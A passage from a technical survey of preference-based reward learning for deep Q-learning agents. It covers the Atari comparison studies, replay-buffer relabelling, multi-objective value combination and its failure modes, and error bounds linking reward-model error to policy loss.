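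This choice caused a problem in Seaquest, where the player commands a submarine that must surface for air. The agent never learned to surface, because staying down gave it more time to shoot enemies, which more than made up for the small penalty for losing. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) advises researchers who force episodes to a fixed length to explain how this biases the set of optimal policies, as it did in Seaquest.

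### Scores on nine Atari games

Six of the nine games came from earlier work. Ibarz and colleagues added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because an agent that explores at random rarely finds any reward in them. Their first baseline only imitated the demonstrations. They report in the abstract that the agent with comparisons beat this baseline in seven games, but in the results section that it did so in every game except Private Eye. In most of the games, about 1,100 labels were enough to beat the baseline.

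The agent also beat the human expert in Pong and Enduro. The expert was weak at both games, averaging −8 in Pong, where a negative score is a loss, and 641 in Enduro.

Without demonstrations, the agent made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. In Q\*bert, 1,100 labels with demonstrations gave a better result than 6,800 without. Even a fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, helped considerably. In Enduro, demonstrations hurt performance because the margin loss kept pushing the agent to imitate an expert it had already outperformed. Phasing this loss out during training raised the Enduro score but lowered the scores in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

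An appendix compares the agent with DQfD trained on the true reward. The learned-reward scores come from runs that used all 6,800 labels and the labels generated automatically from demonstrations.

| Game | DQfD, learned reward | DQfD, true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 |
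| Pong | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 |

Training on the true reward gave the higher score in seven games, by a factor of 3 in Hero and 25 in Seaquest. Ibarz and colleagues caution that the scores in the table are not directly comparable, because the agent trained on the true reward saw it at every step, while the other had feedback on less than 1% of steps. They say that DQfD would do very poorly if it saw the true reward that rarely, but they do not report scores for that case.

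The comparison is uneven in other ways too. The true-reward column matches the scores Hester and colleagues published, which average each run's best 3-million-step stretch, whereas Ibarz and colleagues measured their agents at the end of training. Hester and colleagues also trained the "true reward" agent on a compressed version of the reward, $\mathrm{sign}(r)\log(1+|r|)$, which turns a reward of 25,000 into 10.1 and a reward of 10 into 2.4.

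In Pong, the agent trained on the learned reward scored 19, slightly above the 16.7 that Hester and colleagues' baseline, a similar Q-learner without demonstrations, scored on the true reward. In Hero, the same baseline scored 22,290, well below the 35,000 scored by the agent trained on the learned reward with demonstrations. Good demonstrations in Hero made up for much of what the comparisons left out.

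A comparison shows which of two clips earned more reward, but not how much more. The oracle gives the same label to a pair of clips worth 10 and 11 as to a pair worth 10 and 100. The reward model can learn that the second gap is larger only from other pairs that link the two values through rewards in between. Ibarz and colleagues give this as another reason for the low Seaquest score, since the labels did not show how much more the player earns by bringing divers to the surface than by shooting.

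### Q-learning against policy gradients

A second appendix compares the Q-learner without demonstrations to the policy-gradient agent of Christiano and colleagues on the six games both groups used.

| Game | Q-learner, 6,800 labels | Q-learner, 3,400 labels | Policy gradient, 5,500 labels | Policy gradient, 3,300 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 3,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 100 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
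| Enduro | 1,600 | 1,400 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | 19 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Q\*bert | 5,800 | 7,800 | 13,000 | 5,000 |
| Seaquest | 1,000 | 800 | 1,200 | 800 |

Neither method is better overall. The Q-learner did better in Breakout and Enduro, the policy-gradient agent did better in Beamrider, and the two were close in Pong and Seaquest. The comparisons are uneven because the label budgets differ, and because Christiano and colleagues averaged several reward models while Ibarz and colleagues used one. Chance also affects the scores considerably. In Beamrider and Q\*bert, the Q-learner scored higher with half the labels, which is hard to explain except by variation between runs.

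The zero in Enduro has little to do with the learned reward. Christiano and colleagues report that their policy-gradient agent struggled in that game even with the real score, because random exploration rarely gets it past another car. The table does show that Q-learning can work with a changing reward when the agent recomputes the rewards for its old experience. Ibarz and colleagues did not test the method with stored rewards, so we can't tell from their study how much recomputing them contributed.

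### Relabelling since 2018

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) ran that test three years later in *PEBBLE*. They trained simulated robots from comparisons using soft actor-critic, a relative of deep Q-learning for continuous actions such as joint torques. An agent cannot list every possible torque and take the one with the highest Q-value, so soft actor-critic trains a second network, alongside the Q-network, to choose actions with high Q-values. Like the deep Q-network, soft actor-critic learns from a replay buffer.

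Lee and colleagues stored a reward with each transition but recomputed every reward in the buffer whenever they updated the reward model. On a four-legged walking task with 1,400 comparisons, the agent with this relabelling did significantly better than the agent without it, averaged over ten runs. They tested this on only one task, but the test isolates the effect of relabelling, which the Atari study did not do.

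They also replaced the demonstrations with an exploration phase. Before asking for any comparisons, the agent spent 10,000 steps seeking out unfamiliar states, with a reward that grew with the distance between its current state and similar ones in the buffer. This gave the judge varied clips to compare. The agent could later relabel these transitions with the learned reward and reuse them for training.

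With 1,400 comparisons from a scripted judge, PEBBLE matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward in three walking and running tasks. A policy-gradient agent with as many as 2,100 comparisons did not match the same agent trained on the true reward. Part of PEBBLE's advantage came from the exploration phase, which also improved the policy-gradient agent in two of the three tasks.

PEBBLE instead bounds the reward by ending each of its three reward models in a tanh function, which keeps the output between −1 and 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, this limits the discounted sum of rewards to 100 in magnitude, as clipping did for the Atari agents, but preserves differences in size between rewards of the same sign.

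As long as the reward model stays fixed between updates, relabelling the whole buffer gives the same rewards as scoring each batch when it is sampled, but the amount of computation can differ. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a review, calls the computation needed for relabelling the main limitation of this approach. In the Atari study, scoring batches of 32 every four steps took at least 8 predictions per agent step, while relabelling a million transitions after each round would have taken 10. With larger batches, relabelling can take fewer predictions than scoring each batch. PEBBLE's walking agents trained on batches of 1,024 and updated the reward model every 20,000 steps. Relabelling even a million transitions that often takes 50 predictions per step, while scoring each batch takes 1,024 per gradient step.

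Later researchers still relabel the whole buffer. *PRIMT* (2025) builds all the methods it compares on PEBBLE and relabels the buffer with every new reward model, though it collects feedback from large pretrained models instead of people. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) fits the reward to ratings instead of comparisons, but it also asks for feedback most often early in training, as the Atari studies did.

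In offline training, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded transitions, the reward model needs to score each transition only once. *PrefMoE* (2026) first fits a reward model to a fixed set of human comparisons, then scores every transition, and finally trains a policy with implicit Q-learning, a method that avoids relying on Q-values for actions missing from the data. The rewards never go out of date, but no new labels arrive to correct the reward model. Ibarz and colleagues had found that agents trained on a frozen reward model sometimes learned to exploit its errors.

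*Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic, 2026) describes the closest recent successor to the Atari method, a deep Q-network trained to control traffic lights at a simulated four-way junction. A small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, judged pairs of clips, which a template had turned into text describing queues, traffic density and the current light. Every 5,000 steps, the algorithm drew 5,120 random pairs, sent the language model the 1,024 on which its three reward models disagreed most, refitted the reward models, and relabelled the rewards in the replay buffer. Ibarz and colleagues had found no benefit from choosing clips by disagreement, but Lee and colleagues found that it helped in their harder tasks.

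Zhao and colleagues used about 20,000 labels per run, three times as many as the full Atari schedule, at a cost of 10 to 20 US cents. They discarded the 44% of pairs for which the language model declined to choose. For the first 20,000 steps, their agent learned more slowly than deep Q-networks with fixed, hand-written rewards. They tentatively attribute this to the reward model changing along with the policy. Relabelling gives all stored transitions rewards from the same model, but early in training that model has been trained on few comparisons, so the agent learns from the model's mistakes until better labels arrive.

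## How are several learned objectives combined in one Q-learning agent?

The traffic-light controller of Zhao and colleagues had two goals, moving vehicles through a junction and limiting carbon emissions, but its Q-network trained on a single number per step. Q-learning needs one number because it picks the action with the highest value, and pairs such as (5, 2) and (3, 4) cannot be ranked until someone decides how much each objective counts. A designer can build that decision into the judgements, the reward or the Q-values. Combining the Q-values in the obvious way can produce a bad policy even if every reward model and Q-network is exact.

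### Three designs

Suppose the warehouse managers want the cart to deliver parcels quickly and keep its distance from workers. The simplest design fits one reward model to overall judgements. Judges compare two clips and say which is better overall. They weigh speed against distance themselves, so the designer sets no weights. Training then proceeds as it would with one objective. If the managers later want more caution, they need new judgements, a new reward model and a retrained Q-network.

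A designer can instead fit one reward model per objective and add the rewards before Q-learning. Some judges compare clips for speed, others compare them for safety, and the Q-network trains on the weighted sum:

$$y = \sum_i w_i\, \hat r_i(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The weights are explicit in this approach, and changing them doesn't require changing the reward models, although the Q-network has to be trained again on the new sum. The weights need to be chosen carefully because a wrong one distorts the Q-values. Comparisons also don't determine the scale of each reward model, so equal weights may not give two objectives equal influence.

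The third design trains a separate Q-network for each objective and combines the outputs only when the cart has to act:

$$y_i = \hat r_i(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_i(s',a'), \qquad a = \arg\max_a \sum_i w_i\, Q_i(s,a)$$

Learning a separate Q-function for each objective is appealing because managers could change the weights after training without retraining. But the weighted sum of these Q-values usually differs from the Q-value for the weighted sum of the rewards.

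### When Q-values add up

For a fixed policy, Q-values do add up:

$$Q^{\pi}_w(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_i w_i\, r_{i,t}\Big] = \sum_i w_i\, Q^{\pi}_i(s,a)$$

This follows because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. It holds for any policy, as long as all the objectives share that policy and the same discount factor.

For optimal policies and non-negative weights, the equation becomes an inequality:

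$$Q^*_w(s,a) \le \sum_i w_i\, Q^*_i(s,a)$$

The best policy for a mixture of objectives cannot get a higher return on any one of them than a policy optimized for that objective alone. It can match these specialized policies on every objective with nonzero weight only if a single policy is best for all of those objectives.

The gap can be large enough to change which action the agent chooses. Suppose the cart has two objectives, each with weight one half, and $\gamma = 0.9$. It can enter a compromise loop that gives a reward of (0.6, 0.6) on every step forever. Or it can wait one step for no reward and reach a fork between two endless loops, one giving (1, 0) per step and the other (0, 1).

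| Plan | Objective 1 | Objective 2 | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise loop | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Wait, then take the (1, 0) loop | 9 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Wait, then take the (0, 1) loop | 0 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Wait, with each objective maximised separately | 9 | 9 | 9 |

A loop that gives a reward of 1 per step has a value of $1/(1-0.9) = 10$ at the fork, and so 9 one step earlier. The Q-network for objective 1 correctly gives waiting a value of 9, since a cart maximizing only objective 1 would take the (1, 0) loop. The Q-network for objective 2 also correctly gives 9, because of the other loop. The weighted sum of these values is 9, so the cart waits instead of taking the compromise worth 6. But it can enter only one loop at the fork, so it gets a weighted value of only 4.5.

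The policy loss is 1.5, a quarter of the return the cart could have achieved. More judgements or more training would not reduce it, because the rewards and both Q-functions are already correct. Weighting the same Q-values differently would not help either, because both Q-networks give waiting a higher value than the compromise.

### Agents that wait forever

The result is worse if the cart can also stay at the fork. Staying delays each loop by one step, so each separate Q-function gives staying a value of $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, and the weighted sum is 9. Entering either loop has a weighted sum of only $0.5 \times 10 = 5$. The same comparison recurs at every step, so the cart stays at the fork and never collects any reward.

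Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, use the term "attractor" for a state where the agent waits instead of pursuing any of its goals. They show that, with two equally valuable goals, an attractor arises whenever the discount factor is above 0.5. They compare the agent to the donkey that starves between food and water, but point out that breaking ties at random would not help it, because waiting scores strictly higher than pursuing either goal.

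In one navigation example, an agent has a wall to the south and fruit two steps away to the north, east and west. Moving towards one fruit means moving away from the other two. If each fruit has its own Q-function and their values are summed, a step towards one fruit scores $\gamma + 2\gamma^3$, or about 2.36 at $\gamma = 0.9$. Walking into the wall leaves the agent where it is and scores $3\gamma^2 = 2.43$, so the agent walks into the wall indefinitely.

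The same behaviour appeared in Pac-Boy, a simplified Pac-Man with 75 possible fruit positions and two ghosts. Each fruit position had its own learner. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent went straight to the middle of the maze and stood there until a ghost came close. With a discount factor of 0.4, the same design played almost optimally.

A low discount factor therefore removes the problem, but it also gives distant rewards almost no weight. Laroche and colleagues prove that there are no attractors if every move can be undone, no reward is negative and $\gamma$ is at most $1/(|A|-1)$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. With four actions the limit is one third, so a reward three steps away keeps less than 4% of its value. The near-optimal play at $\gamma = 0.4$ also depended on the game, in which going to the nearest fruit is a good strategy.

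### Evaluating the policy the agent will follow

The error comes from each Q-function having its own maximum. The remedy is to choose one next action for all of them and let each Q-function evaluate that action:

$$y_i = \hat r_i(s,a) + \gamma\, Q_i(s',a^*), \qquad a^* = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_j w_j\, Q_j(s',a')$$

In the example, the two loops tie at the fork, so suppose $a^*$ is the (1, 0) loop. Waiting then has a value of 9 for objective 1 and 0 for objective 2. The weighted sum is 4.5, and the cart takes the compromise loop.

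*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) describes a design in which each sub-agent has its own reward and reports its Q-values to an arbitrator, which picks the action with the highest sum. Russell and Zimdars found that the overall behaviour is suboptimal if the sub-agents use Q-learning, but optimal if they use Sarsa, whose target contains the value of the action that the agent actually takes next. With Sarsa, all the sub-agents evaluate the same policy, so the sum of their Q-values is the overall Q-value for that policy.

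Laroche and colleagues prove a matching result for the update with $a^*$, provided that every Q-function receives the full state. Multiplying each target by its weight and adding gives

$$\sum_i w_i\, y_i = \sum_i w_i\, \hat r_i(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \sum_i w_i\, Q_i(s',a')$$

which is the ordinary Bellman target for the summed reward. The corrected method therefore finds the same policy as adding the rewards first, while still recording what each objective contributes. It gives up the free change of weights, because a new weight vector changes $a^*$ and with it every target.

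Separate Q-functions can be much easier to learn than a single combined one. Laroche and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 labelled states of a small fruit-collecting task. The values from separate maximisation gave a worse policy than the true optimal values when both were exact, but the networks learned them more easily. Splitting the target by fruit sped up learning further. In Pac-Boy, each learner needed only the agent's position and whether one particular fruit was still there.

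The convergence proof no longer holds with such a reduced state, because a learner that sees only one fruit can't predict how the other fruits will affect the agent's movement. Even so, the shared-action method converged in all the experiments and came close to optimal play at $\gamma = 0.9$. It also handled noise better, outperforming separate maximisation at $\gamma = 0.4$ even when the noise in its own rewards had 100 times the variance. The noise experiment did not test the repeated errors that a fixed reward model makes.

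Tajmajer (2017), in *Modular Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning with Decision Values*, rescaled the Q-values of separate deep Q-networks before combining them, because their ranges may differ widely. In every state, each network's worst action scored 0 and its best scored 1. He then showed that adding these scores can favor a bad action. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner approaching a wall can turn left, go straight or turn right. One network scores these actions 0, 0.6 and 1, and another scores them 1, 0.5 and 0. The totals are 1, 1.1 and 1, so the robot goes straight into the wall.

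Rescaling in every state discards the size of the differences between Q-values, so a network whose Q-values differ by 0.01 gets as much influence as one whose values differ by 100. Tajmajer therefore trained each network to also estimate the size of the rewards and penalties ahead, and used this estimate to weight the network's scores. If collision avoidance has a weight of 1 near the wall and cleaning has 0.1, the totals become 0.1, 0.65 and 1, and the robot turns right. The weights do not solve the waiting problem, because each network still trains on its own maximum. In the cart example, both networks would score waiting 1 and the compromise 0, so the agent would wait under any positive weights.

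### How the best value depends on the weights

Let $w$ be the weight on objective 1 and $1-w$ the weight on objective 2. Each of the cart's three plans has a value that changes linearly with $w$. The compromise is worth 6 at any weight, waiting for the (1, 0) loop is worth $9w$, and waiting for the (0, 1) loop is worth $9(1-w)$. The best achievable value is the largest of these:

$$V^*(w) = \max\{\,6,\; 9w,\; 9(1-w)\,\}$$

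The optimal value falls from 9 at $w=0$ to 6 at $w=1/3$, stays there until $w=2/3$, and rises back to 9 at $w=1$. In general, the optimal value is a maximum over policies of functions that are linear in the weights, so it is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Maximising each objective separately gives the line that joins the values at the extreme weights. Here that line is flat at 9, which is 3 above the true optimum for all weights between $w=1/3$ and $w=2/3$.

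A designer can also use the shape of the graph to choose which weights to train for. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mossalam, Assael and colleagues, 2016) uses it to build a set of deep Q-networks that covers all possible weights. Each network outputs one Q-value per objective for each action. The algorithm trains first at the extreme weights. It then compares the corners of the graph, where two known policies tie, and trains at the one where a policy not yet found could improve the value most.

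For the cart, training at the extreme weights finds the plans worth (9, 0) and (0, 9), which tie at $w = 0.5$ with a value of 4.5. An undiscovered plan could be worth up to 9 at that weight, so the algorithm trains there and finds (6, 6). This creates new corners at one third and two thirds. Training at both finds nothing better, so the search ends after five runs. Starting each run from the network trained for the nearest earlier weights saves time. In a submarine game with image input, Mossalam and colleagues got much better results by copying all the layers except the last than by starting from scratch.

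### Envelope Q-learning

Training a new network for every corner becomes expensive when there are many objectives. Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, trained a single network for all weights. It takes the state and a weight vector $w$ as input. For each action it outputs a vector $\mathbf{Q}(s,a,w)$, with one expected return per objective under the policy for those weights. The target is also a vector:

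$$\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{r} + \gamma\, \mathbf{Q}(s',a^*,w^*), \qquad (a^*,w^*) = \arg\max_{a',\,w'}\; w^{\top}\mathbf{Q}(s',a',w')$$

The envelope update takes the maximum over both actions and weight vectors $w'$, but it scores every candidate with the current weights $w$. This lets the network reuse a policy that it learned for other weights. Suppose a transition gives no reward and leads to the cart's starting point, and the current weights are one half each. For these weights, the network has learned only the value (9, 0) for waiting, which scores 4.5. For weights of 0.4 and 0.6, it has already learned the value (6, 6) for the compromise, which scores 6 under the current weights. A maximum over actions alone would give the target $0.9 \times (9,0) = (8.1, 0)$. The envelope update gives $0.9 \times (6,6) = (5.4, 5.4)$, which has a higher weighted value.

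The waiting error does not recur, because all the entries of a vector describe the same policy. The update can choose between (9, 0), (0, 9) and (6, 6), but it cannot combine the 9s from two different policies into (9, 9).

Yang and colleagues prove that each exact round of updates multiplies the largest error in weighted value by at most $\gamma$, as in ordinary Q-learning. The guarantee covers only the weighted value $w^\top \mathbf{Q}$, not each entry of $\mathbf{Q}$. With equal weights, (10, 0) and (0, 10) are equally good at the fork, so the network may settle on either.

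The algorithm cannot search all weights, so it draws a random set for each batch and takes the maximum over that set. It can pair any stored transition with any of these weights because the buffer holds the whole reward vector. Training begins with a squared-error loss on the vectors and gradually shifts to a loss on the weighted values alone, because the vector loss is hard to minimise directly.

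The main baseline was a similar network that maximizes over actions only. One test used a binary tree with 64 leaves. Each leaf held a fruit with different amounts of six nutrients, and each fruit was the best choice for some weighting of the nutrients. Envelope Q-learning scored 0.987 and the baseline 0.914 on a measure that combines how many of the best solutions an agent finds with how many of its solutions are among the best. In a restaurant-booking dialogue task that trades success against brevity, envelope Q-learning had an average weighted return of 2.65, compared with 2.38 for the baseline. The environment supplied the rewards in all these tests.

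### Why the combination has to be linear

Suppose the warehouse serves two customers and the managers care about whichever is worse off. The agent must then maximise the smaller of the two returns, and the Bellman equation no longer applies.

To see why, suppose the cart has just earned 4 for customer A and nothing for customer B. One delivery remains, worth 4 to whichever customer receives it, discounted by 0.9. Serving B gives totals of (4, 3.6) and serving A again gives (7.6, 0), so the cart should serve B, which raises the smaller total from 0 to 3.6. If the earlier delivery had gone to B, the cart should serve A. Its position and load are the same in both cases, so a Q-function of the current state can't rank the two actions correctly in both.

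When objectives are combined as a weighted sum, the rewards already collected add the same amount to the score of every option. The agent can therefore ignore them, which is why the Bellman equation needs only future rewards. With a non-linear combination, the best action can depend on the rewards already collected. As with other history-dependent rewards, the remedy is to add the missing information to the state, in this case the total for each objective so far and the amount of discounting already applied. This can greatly increase the number of states.

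Taking the smaller reward at every step would keep the Bellman equation valid but change the goal. Each delivery gives one customer a reward of 4 and the other 0, so the smaller reward is always 0 and delivering gains the cart nothing. When outcomes are random, it also matters whether the minimum is taken before or after averaging. A cart that flips a coin at the fork averages 4.5 on each objective, but in every run one objective gets 0. The minimum is therefore 4.5 if taken after averaging and 0 if taken before. A weighted sum gives the same result in either order.

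Linear weights can also rule out compromises. If the compromise loop gave a reward of (0.4, 0.4) per step, it would be worth 4 under any weights, while the better of the two waiting plans is always worth at least 4.5. No weights would make the compromise optimal, even if everyone involved preferred (4, 4) to (9, 0). Envelope Q-learning has the same limit because it finds only policies that are best for some set of linear weights.

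### Overall judgements at a traffic junction

All these methods need rewards, which the environment supplied in most of the experiments so far. Zhao and colleagues tested a single reward model fitted to a language model's overall preferences. They told the language model to favour lower emissions as long as throughput fell little or not at all. It assessed each clip on both objectives separately before giving an overall preference.

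The agent with the learned reward was compared with a deep Q-network trained on a hand-written reward, $\alpha$ times the number of vehicles through the junction plus $1-\alpha$ times an emissions term. Of nine values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.9, 0.7 worked best and was used for the comparison. After training, traffic emitted about 65 grams of carbon per second under the agent with the learned reward and about 60 under the hand-tuned one, with similar throughput. Both agents did better than agents trained on throughput or emissions alone.

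The learned reward thus led to emissions within about 8% of those from the hand-tuned reward, without a search over weights. It is hard to say whether the remaining 5-gram difference is an error, because the experiment has true values for throughput and for emissions but not for their combination. The researchers chose $\alpha$ by watching simulated traffic and several measurements, while the language model followed a sentence about priorities, so the two may reflect different trade-offs.

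Zhao and colleagues discarded the 44% of labels that expressed no preference, but these may also have held useful information. If a judge has no preference between a clip with more traffic and one with less carbon, that directly shows how much extra carbon the judge would accept for each additional vehicle. But the language model gave the same answer when it was unsure, so the researchers could not separate real ties from confusion.

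A second experiment changed only the instructions. Traffic was equal in both directions, and throughput was nearly equal when the instructions stated no priority. When they gave priority to north-south traffic because of buses, its share rose to 58%. When they mentioned possible emergency vehicles, it rose to 77%. Instructions can therefore change the trade-off but not set it precisely, and each new instruction requires new labels and a new training run.

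### A learned reward vector

*Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Luan and Jia, 2025) combines preference comparisons with envelope Q-learning in a method called Pb-MORL. The reward model outputs a vector $\hat{\mathbf r}(s,a)$ with one entry per objective. The judge sees two clips and a weight vector $w$, and says which clip is better under those weights. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of each choice from the clips' discounted sums of $w^\top \hat{\mathbf r}$.

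The weights have to vary from question to question. If they were always equal, a step worth (1, 0) and a step worth (0, 1) would both score 0.5, and no number of comparisons could distinguish them. Asking about the same pair of clips under weights of 0.9 and 0.1 distinguishes the two steps. In each round of questions, Mu and colleagues sampled 300 pairs of clips and labelled each under 10 weight vectors, for a total of 3,000 labels, almost half as many as in Ibarz and colleagues' entire Atari schedule. They then updated the reward model and relabelled the rewards in the replay buffer.

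A program with access to the true reward supplied all the labels. People would find the questions hard, because they would have to say which clip is better if, for example, speed counted for 37% and safety for 63%, which is harder than saying which is better overall.

Mu and colleagues compared Pb-MORL with envelope Q-learning using the true reward vector, over five random seeds. Pb-MORL matched envelope Q-learning in average weighted return on the submarine and fruit-tree tasks. On a task of gathering gold and gems among enemies, Pb-MORL's average weighted return approached the optimum, but its set of trade-offs was poorer. Mu and colleagues suggest that the reward model was imprecise about rare events, since almost every reward in that task is 0.

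On two further tasks, managing an energy store and driving on a three-lane road, Pb-MORL achieved a higher average return than the agent with the true reward. This may have been because the learned reward was easier to optimise. In the driving task, the agent with the true reward improved, fell back sharply and recovered only slowly, while the Pb-MORL agent had no such setback. Mu and colleagues instead argue that comparisons guide the agent more flexibly than the reward itself. That explanation is less likely, because the program computed every label from the true reward, so the labels contained no extra knowledge of the goal.

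They also prove that comparisons can identify every policy for which no objective can improve without making another worse, including compromises that linear weights miss. The proof relies on comparing every pair of policies on each objective separately. Their training algorithm instead uses envelope Q-learning with linear weights, so it still misses those compromises.

### One reward model per judge

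Pb-MORL trains one reward model on all the labels, which is reasonable if they come from one judge. But suppose one judge always prefers the faster of two clips and another always prefers the slower. Together they choose each clip half the time, so the Bradley-Terry model fits best with a reward difference of 0, which gives the agent no reason to favor either clip. The fit would be the same if both judges were indifferent, so the reward model can't distinguish strong disagreement from indifference.

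*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) fits a separate reward model to each judge. It trains six policies at once, each on a different weighted sum of the learned rewards, and adjusts the weights during training so that the policies spread over the possible trade-offs. The policies share one replay buffer, and the algorithm relabels the buffer's rewards for every judge after each update. *LEMUR* uses soft actor-critic, so its results are not direct evidence about deep Q-networks.

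The tests used a simulated lunar lander, two running robots and a robot arm that closes a drawer. Two scripted judges rewarded different things, such as fast running and low effort. LEMUR came closest overall to an agent trained on the judges' true rewards. Fitting a single reward model to the pooled labels led to almost no progress.

Separate reward models alone don't seem to explain the difference in that comparison, because another baseline also learned one reward per judge, then averaged them and trained a single policy, and it stayed just as flat. LEMUR adds a set of policies to this baseline. No single policy can run both fast and slowly, and the scoring favors having several, since for each judge Adikari and colleagues count the best of the six policies, while a single-policy method has only one.

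A fairer test compares LEMUR with Pb-MORL's reward learning, which also had six policies. The score is the volume of outcomes that the policies match or beat on every objective. On one running robot, LEMUR scored 3.67 million and Pb-MORL 2.27 million. On the other three tasks, the two were within one standard deviation of each other, and Pb-MORL had the higher average on two. Separate reward models therefore clearly helped on one of the four tasks.

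Each judge in the LEMUR experiments usually answered 3,900 questions, though as few as 260 produced adequate policies in one task. Removing reward relabelling lowered returns modestly, and removing the shared buffer did much more harm. In a small trial with human judges, two of the researchers each answered 200 questions in under half an hour. Training on one judge's answers alone produced long bounding strides, training on the other's produced a low crouch, and LEMUR learned a policy that balanced the two.

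### Relabelling weights is different from relabelling rewards

An agent that takes weights as an input usually stores its current weights with each transition. Some researchers later overwrite these with the trade-off the agent achieved. The idea comes from hindsight experience replay, a method for robots with a target position. If the robot misses its target, the algorithm relabels the attempt as a successful attempt to reach the place where the robot ended up.

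Reward relabelling replaces an outdated reward prediction with a newer one without changing the weights. Weight relabelling keeps the reward vector but changes the weights, so the transition trains the agent for a different trade-off. For example, if the cart was following equal weights but ended up in the (1, 0) loop, the algorithm would store the weights (1, 0).

In September 2026, Bonin, Strickland and Durand tested weight relabelling in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. They ran four algorithms on nine simulated control tasks, with at least 16 random seeds in each of the 36 settings. Relabelling lowered performance by up to four standard deviations in 19 settings, made no clear difference in 16, and helped in one.

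Relabelling did harm because the new weights clustered around whatever trade-off the agent happened to achieve. A simulated hopping robot that falls over after a few dozen steps always achieves much the same trade-off, so the network is rarely trained on any other. Noise in the new weights was not the cause, since the Q-networks fitted their targets better with the relabelled weights than with the original ones in 34 of the 36 settings. In the harmed settings, the agents lost more than a tenth of the baseline's value on 69% of all weight vectors.

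Keeping some of the original weights prevented most of the damage. On one hopping task, relabelling half of the transitions did no harm, but relabelling all of them did severe harm. Bonin and colleagues then mixed each pair of weight vectors, using 75% of the requested vector and 25% of the achieved one. This repaired 16 of the 19 harmed settings and cut the share of neglected weight vectors from 69% to 6%.

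All four algorithms were actor-critic methods with continuous actions, and the rewards were not learned, so the size of the effect in a deep Q-network with a reward model is unknown. Envelope Q-learning also trains on old transitions with new weights, but it draws those weights at random rather than from what the agent achieved, which keeps them spread out. A reward model would make achieved trade-offs even less reliable, because comparisons do not determine the reward's zero point. If one run earned learned rewards of 9 and 0, its achieved weights would be (1, 0). Adding a constant that raises both totals by 9 would change the weights to (0.67, 0.33), even though the cart had done the same thing.

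## How far does an error in the reward move the values and the policy?

A drifting zero point, a badly chosen weight and a judge's mistakes all affect the Q-network by giving some transitions the wrong reward. The harm depends on how much the error accumulates over time and whether it changes which action has the highest Q-value. An error can double every Q-value without changing the agent's actions, but even a slight error can lead to a much worse policy if it changes which action ranks highest.

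### The largest change in the values

Let $Q^*$ be the optimal Q-function for the true reward $r$, and $\hat Q^*$ the optimal Q-function for the learned reward $\hat r$. Suppose the reward model is nowhere wrong by more than $e$, so that $|\hat r(s,a) - r(s,a)| \le e$ for every state and action. Let $\Delta$ be the largest difference between the two Q-functions. Both satisfy the Bellman optimality equation with the same transition probabilities, so subtracting one equation from the other gives

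$$|\hat Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,a)| \le e + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left|\max_{a'} \hat Q^*(s',a') - \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right| \le e + \gamma \Delta$$

The last step holds because if no number in a list moves by more than $\Delta$, the highest number can't either. The inequality covers every state and action, including the pair where the difference is largest. Therefore $\Delta \le e + \gamma\Delta$, and

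$$\Delta \le \frac{e}{1-\gamma}$$

*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) derives the bound this way for two tasks that share an environment and differ only in their rewards. The right-hand side is the sum $e + \gamma e + \gamma^2 e + \dots$, the total discounted error if the reward model makes its largest error at every step forever. The values can move by up to $10e$ with $\gamma = 0.9$, and by up to $100e$ with $\gamma = 0.99$.

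### The largest policy loss

Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy for the true reward and $\hat\pi$ the best policy for the learned one. For any fixed policy, changing the reward by at most $e$ per step changes the value by at most $e/(1-\gamma)$. The policy loss then follows from three comparisons:

1. Switching from the true to the learned reward lowers the value of $\pi^*$ by at most $e/(1-\gamma)$.
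2. Under the learned reward, $\hat\pi$ is at least as good as $\pi^*$.
3. Switching back to the true reward lowers the value of $\hat\pi$ by at most $e/(1-\gamma)$.

Following $\hat\pi$ instead of $\pi^*$ therefore loses at most $2e/(1-\gamma)$.

This assumes that the agent finds $\hat\pi$. A real agent acts on a Q-network, whose values may differ from $\hat Q^*$ by up to some amount $d$. Singh and Yee, in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, worked out what such an error can cost. The agent picks a worse action only if the network ranks it at least as high as the best one. The network can overstate the worse action by $d$ and understate the best by $d$, so a single choice gives up at most $2d$. The same thing can happen at every later step, which makes the total at most $2d/(1-\gamma)$. Adding this loss at the second comparison gives

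$$\text{policy loss} \le \frac{2(e+d)}{1-\gamma}$$

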